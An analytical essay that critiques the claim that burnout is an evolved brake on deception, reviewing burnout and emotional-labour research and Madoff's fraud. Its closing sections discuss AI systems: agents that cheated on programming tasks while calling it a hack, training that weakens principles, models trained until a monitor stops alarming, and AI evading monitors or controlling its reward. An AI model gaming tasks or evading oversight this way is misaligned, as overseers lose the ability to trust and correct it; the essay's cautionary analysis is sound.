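Workload accounts statistically for about 14 percent of the variation in exhaustion, and value congruency for about 7 percent. Conflict with a person's values may therefore contribute to burnout, but it does not appear to be the main cause. The effect of workload is compatible with the essay, which counts rest among the basic drives. But a brake that responds to overwork will mostly stop people who work too hard, whatever their goals.

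*A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues, 2017) applied stricter standards and kept only 25 studies. It found moderately strong evidence that control over one's work protects against exhaustion and that low support increases it. The evidence on workload was more limited.

The best support for the essay's prediction that pretence goes with distress comes from research on emotional labour, the effort of showing the emotions a job requires. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011), a meta-analysis of 95 samples, examined surface acting, in which workers display an emotion they do not feel. Surface acting and the gap between felt and required emotion correlated at 0.39 to 0.48 with signs of impaired well-being.

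Two results in the same meta-analysis count against the brake. Surface acting had only a small negative correlation with performance, between −0.05 and −0.20, whereas a brake would have to reduce what people can do. Deep acting, in which workers try to feel the emotion the job calls for, was only weakly linked to impaired well-being and was associated with higher customer satisfaction. Apparently people can sometimes resolve such a conflict by changing how they feel, which the essay treats as an ability that software would have and people lack. But changing a mood for an afternoon is much easier than changing a basic need.

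Exhaustion may cause pretence as well as result from it. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers* describes a study in which teachers turned to surface acting once they began to feel exhausted. The pretence in these studies is mostly staying pleasant with customers, patients or pupils, and none of it resembles a long-term plan to deceive people for gain.

*Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout* (Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle) used 48 studies of 26,319 people to estimate effects in both directions. Stressful work had a small effect on burnout, while burnout had a larger effect on how stressful people's work later became. This suggests that burnout tends to add to the strain that triggers it instead of relieving it as a brake would. The size of burnout's effect on later stress depended on how much control and support workers had.

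### Whether it stops harmful plans

Even if inner conflict causes burnout, burnout protects other people only if it makes those with harmful aims stop. Shoman and colleagues cite an earlier review that found most burned-out workers keep working. Studies of employees may miss some of those who quit, but the finding still suggests that burnout doesn't reliably make people stop.

Burnout is also common among people whose work helps others. *Digital health interventions for reducing occupational burnout in nurses* cites an estimate that 31 percent of nurses have high emotional exhaustion. In *Physician Engagement in Addressing Health-Related Social Needs and Burnout*, doctors who were highly engaged with their patients' social needs had 1.72 times the odds of high burnout, compared with doctors who were not engaged. The pattern did not appear in every specialty, and the demands of the work might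 explain it better than the doctors' dedication.

*Emotional demands and burnout* (Popucza, 2026) reports a survey of 1,506 people in health care and other human services. Those who found their work meaningful were generally less exhausted, but their exhaustion rose more steeply with the emotional demands of contact with the people they served. Contrary to Popucza's expectation, a sense of purpose did not protect them from those demands. Participants were surveyed only once, so the results cannot show what caused what.

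How much a brake helps depends on whom it stops. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are pursuing a harmful plan and the other 990 are doing useful work:

| Share of harmful plans stopped | Share of useful work stopped | Harmful plans left | Harmful share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 30% | 9 | 1.3% |

In the second case, burnout prevents some harm but stops useful work at the same rate. In the third, it mainly removes conscientious people, so those who mean harm account for a larger share of the remaining activity. Nobody has measured these rates for real deceivers, but the essay's argument depends on something like the first case, and the evidence on nurses and doctors gives no reason to expect it.

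Burnout may also cause harm itself. *Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety* reviewed 21 studies, most of which linked burnout to worse patient safety. Much of this evidence relies on doctors' reports of their own mistakes, which makes it weaker than it looks. According to *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, a recent meta-analysis found no significant links between burnout and safety problems in health-care records. Exhausted doctors may report more errors because they make more, or because they judge their own work more harshly.

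### Frauds and psychopaths

Long-lived frauds are a problem for the claim that people cannot sustain a harmful deception. Bernard Madoff deceived investors for well over a decade, and his scheme collapsed in 2008 because clients wanted to withdraw more money than it held, not because he was too exhausted to continue. His case shows that the limit is less firm than the essay suggests, but one case cannot show how common such people are, since a fraudster who burned out early and gave up might never be noticed.

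The essay addresses a similar objection about psychopaths, who may feel little conflict when they deceive people. It says that they either find it less of a strain to suppress their bodies' signals or pursue simpler plans, and that most are too impulsive to keep up an elaborate deception. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any deceiver who collapses can be counted as evidence that the body limits deception, while any who succeeds can be explained as someone for whom suppression was little strain.

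An independent measure of that strain would solve the problem. The essay proposes testing whether people who can suppress bodily signals with little strain score higher on measures of psychopathy. Even a positive result would leave its main claim in doubt, because it would mean that the strain does least to restrain the people who most need restraining.

### Whether evolution could have built it

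The essay offers no direct evidence that burnout evolved to prevent harm. Natural selection usually favours a trait only if it helps its bearers or their relatives survive and reproduce. A brake on successful deception would mainly help the deceiver's victims. A deceiver without the brake would keep the gains and might leave more descendants than one with it.

A simpler explanation is that fatigue protects the person who feels it. Someone who rests before they are exhausted avoids injury and illness, and someone who loses interest in a fruitless project can turn to a better one. Salamon suggests a similar benefit, that people who have run out of willpower can more easily discover what does motivate them. Burnout could then be a by-product of ordinary fatigue in jobs that do not let people rest or leave. This explanation is also unproven, but it fits the finding that workload matters and does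 not require an evolved mechanism that distinguishes good aims from bad ones.

### Whether an AI would edit the conflict away

The essay's claim about AI depends on the premise that any sufficiently intelligent optimizer will try to edit its own goal if doing so increases its expected score. But an agent that judges the future by its present goal has reason not to change that goal, as with the chess program that could rewrite its own utility function.

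An AI that valued loyalty for its own sake would not delete that value to betray a friend. Deleting it becomes attractive if the system's planner pursues only the gain and treats loyalty as a rule someone else imposed. Such a system had the wrong goal before it edited anything, so the danger did not come from its ability to resolve conflicts. Protected hardware could stop the system from removing the rule, but it would not correct a rule that is badly worded or relies on false information.

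An AI can also lose a principle without choosing to. If acting on the principle lowers its reward in training, reinforcement will tend to weaken the principle, even in a language model that cannot modify itself. A model can also act against a principle without losing it. Some of the agents that cheated on programming tasks called their own approach a hack and submitted it anyway, with no change to their parameters. The essay considers only self-modifying systems, so it leaves out the misbehaviour that researchers have observed so far.

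### Exhaustion as a warning that people override

Exhaustion is a sign that people are working at a rate they cannot sustain, and they can override it for a while to keep up their output. This more modest comparison leaves out the claims about evolution and evil.

Suppose a worker starts with a reserve of 40 units of energy, uses 10 a day and recovers 8. The reserve falls by 2 a day, so the worker can maintain full output for 20 days. After that the worker can sustain only 8 units a day, or fewer if exhaustion has slowed recovery. A manager who watches only output gets no warning until the reserve is gone, although the worker has been getting more tired since the first day. If pay depends on output, the worker also has a reason to hide the tiredness.

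The research fits this reading better than it fits the safety brake. In *The Effect of Emotional Labor on Presenteeism of Chinese Nurses*, exhaustion correlated at 0.48 with presenteeism (going to work while ill). This shows that exhausted people are often still at work, though it does not establish which causes the other. The small correlation between surface acting and performance also makes sense if people can keep up appearances while their well-being declines.

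Developers face a similar problem when they reward a system's output and treat warnings as obstacles to it. If they train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the score can stay high while the fault remains. Like the manager, they would do better to track warnings separately and avoid giving any person or system a reason to silence them.

The comparison with burnout does not show how an AI will behave after it weakens its feedback, or how often this will happen. A worker who ignores exhaustion eventually slows down, but an AI that evades a monitor or controls its own reward may never lose the abilities it needs to continue. Developers therefore cannot count on a breakdown to reveal the problems that the feedback would have caught.
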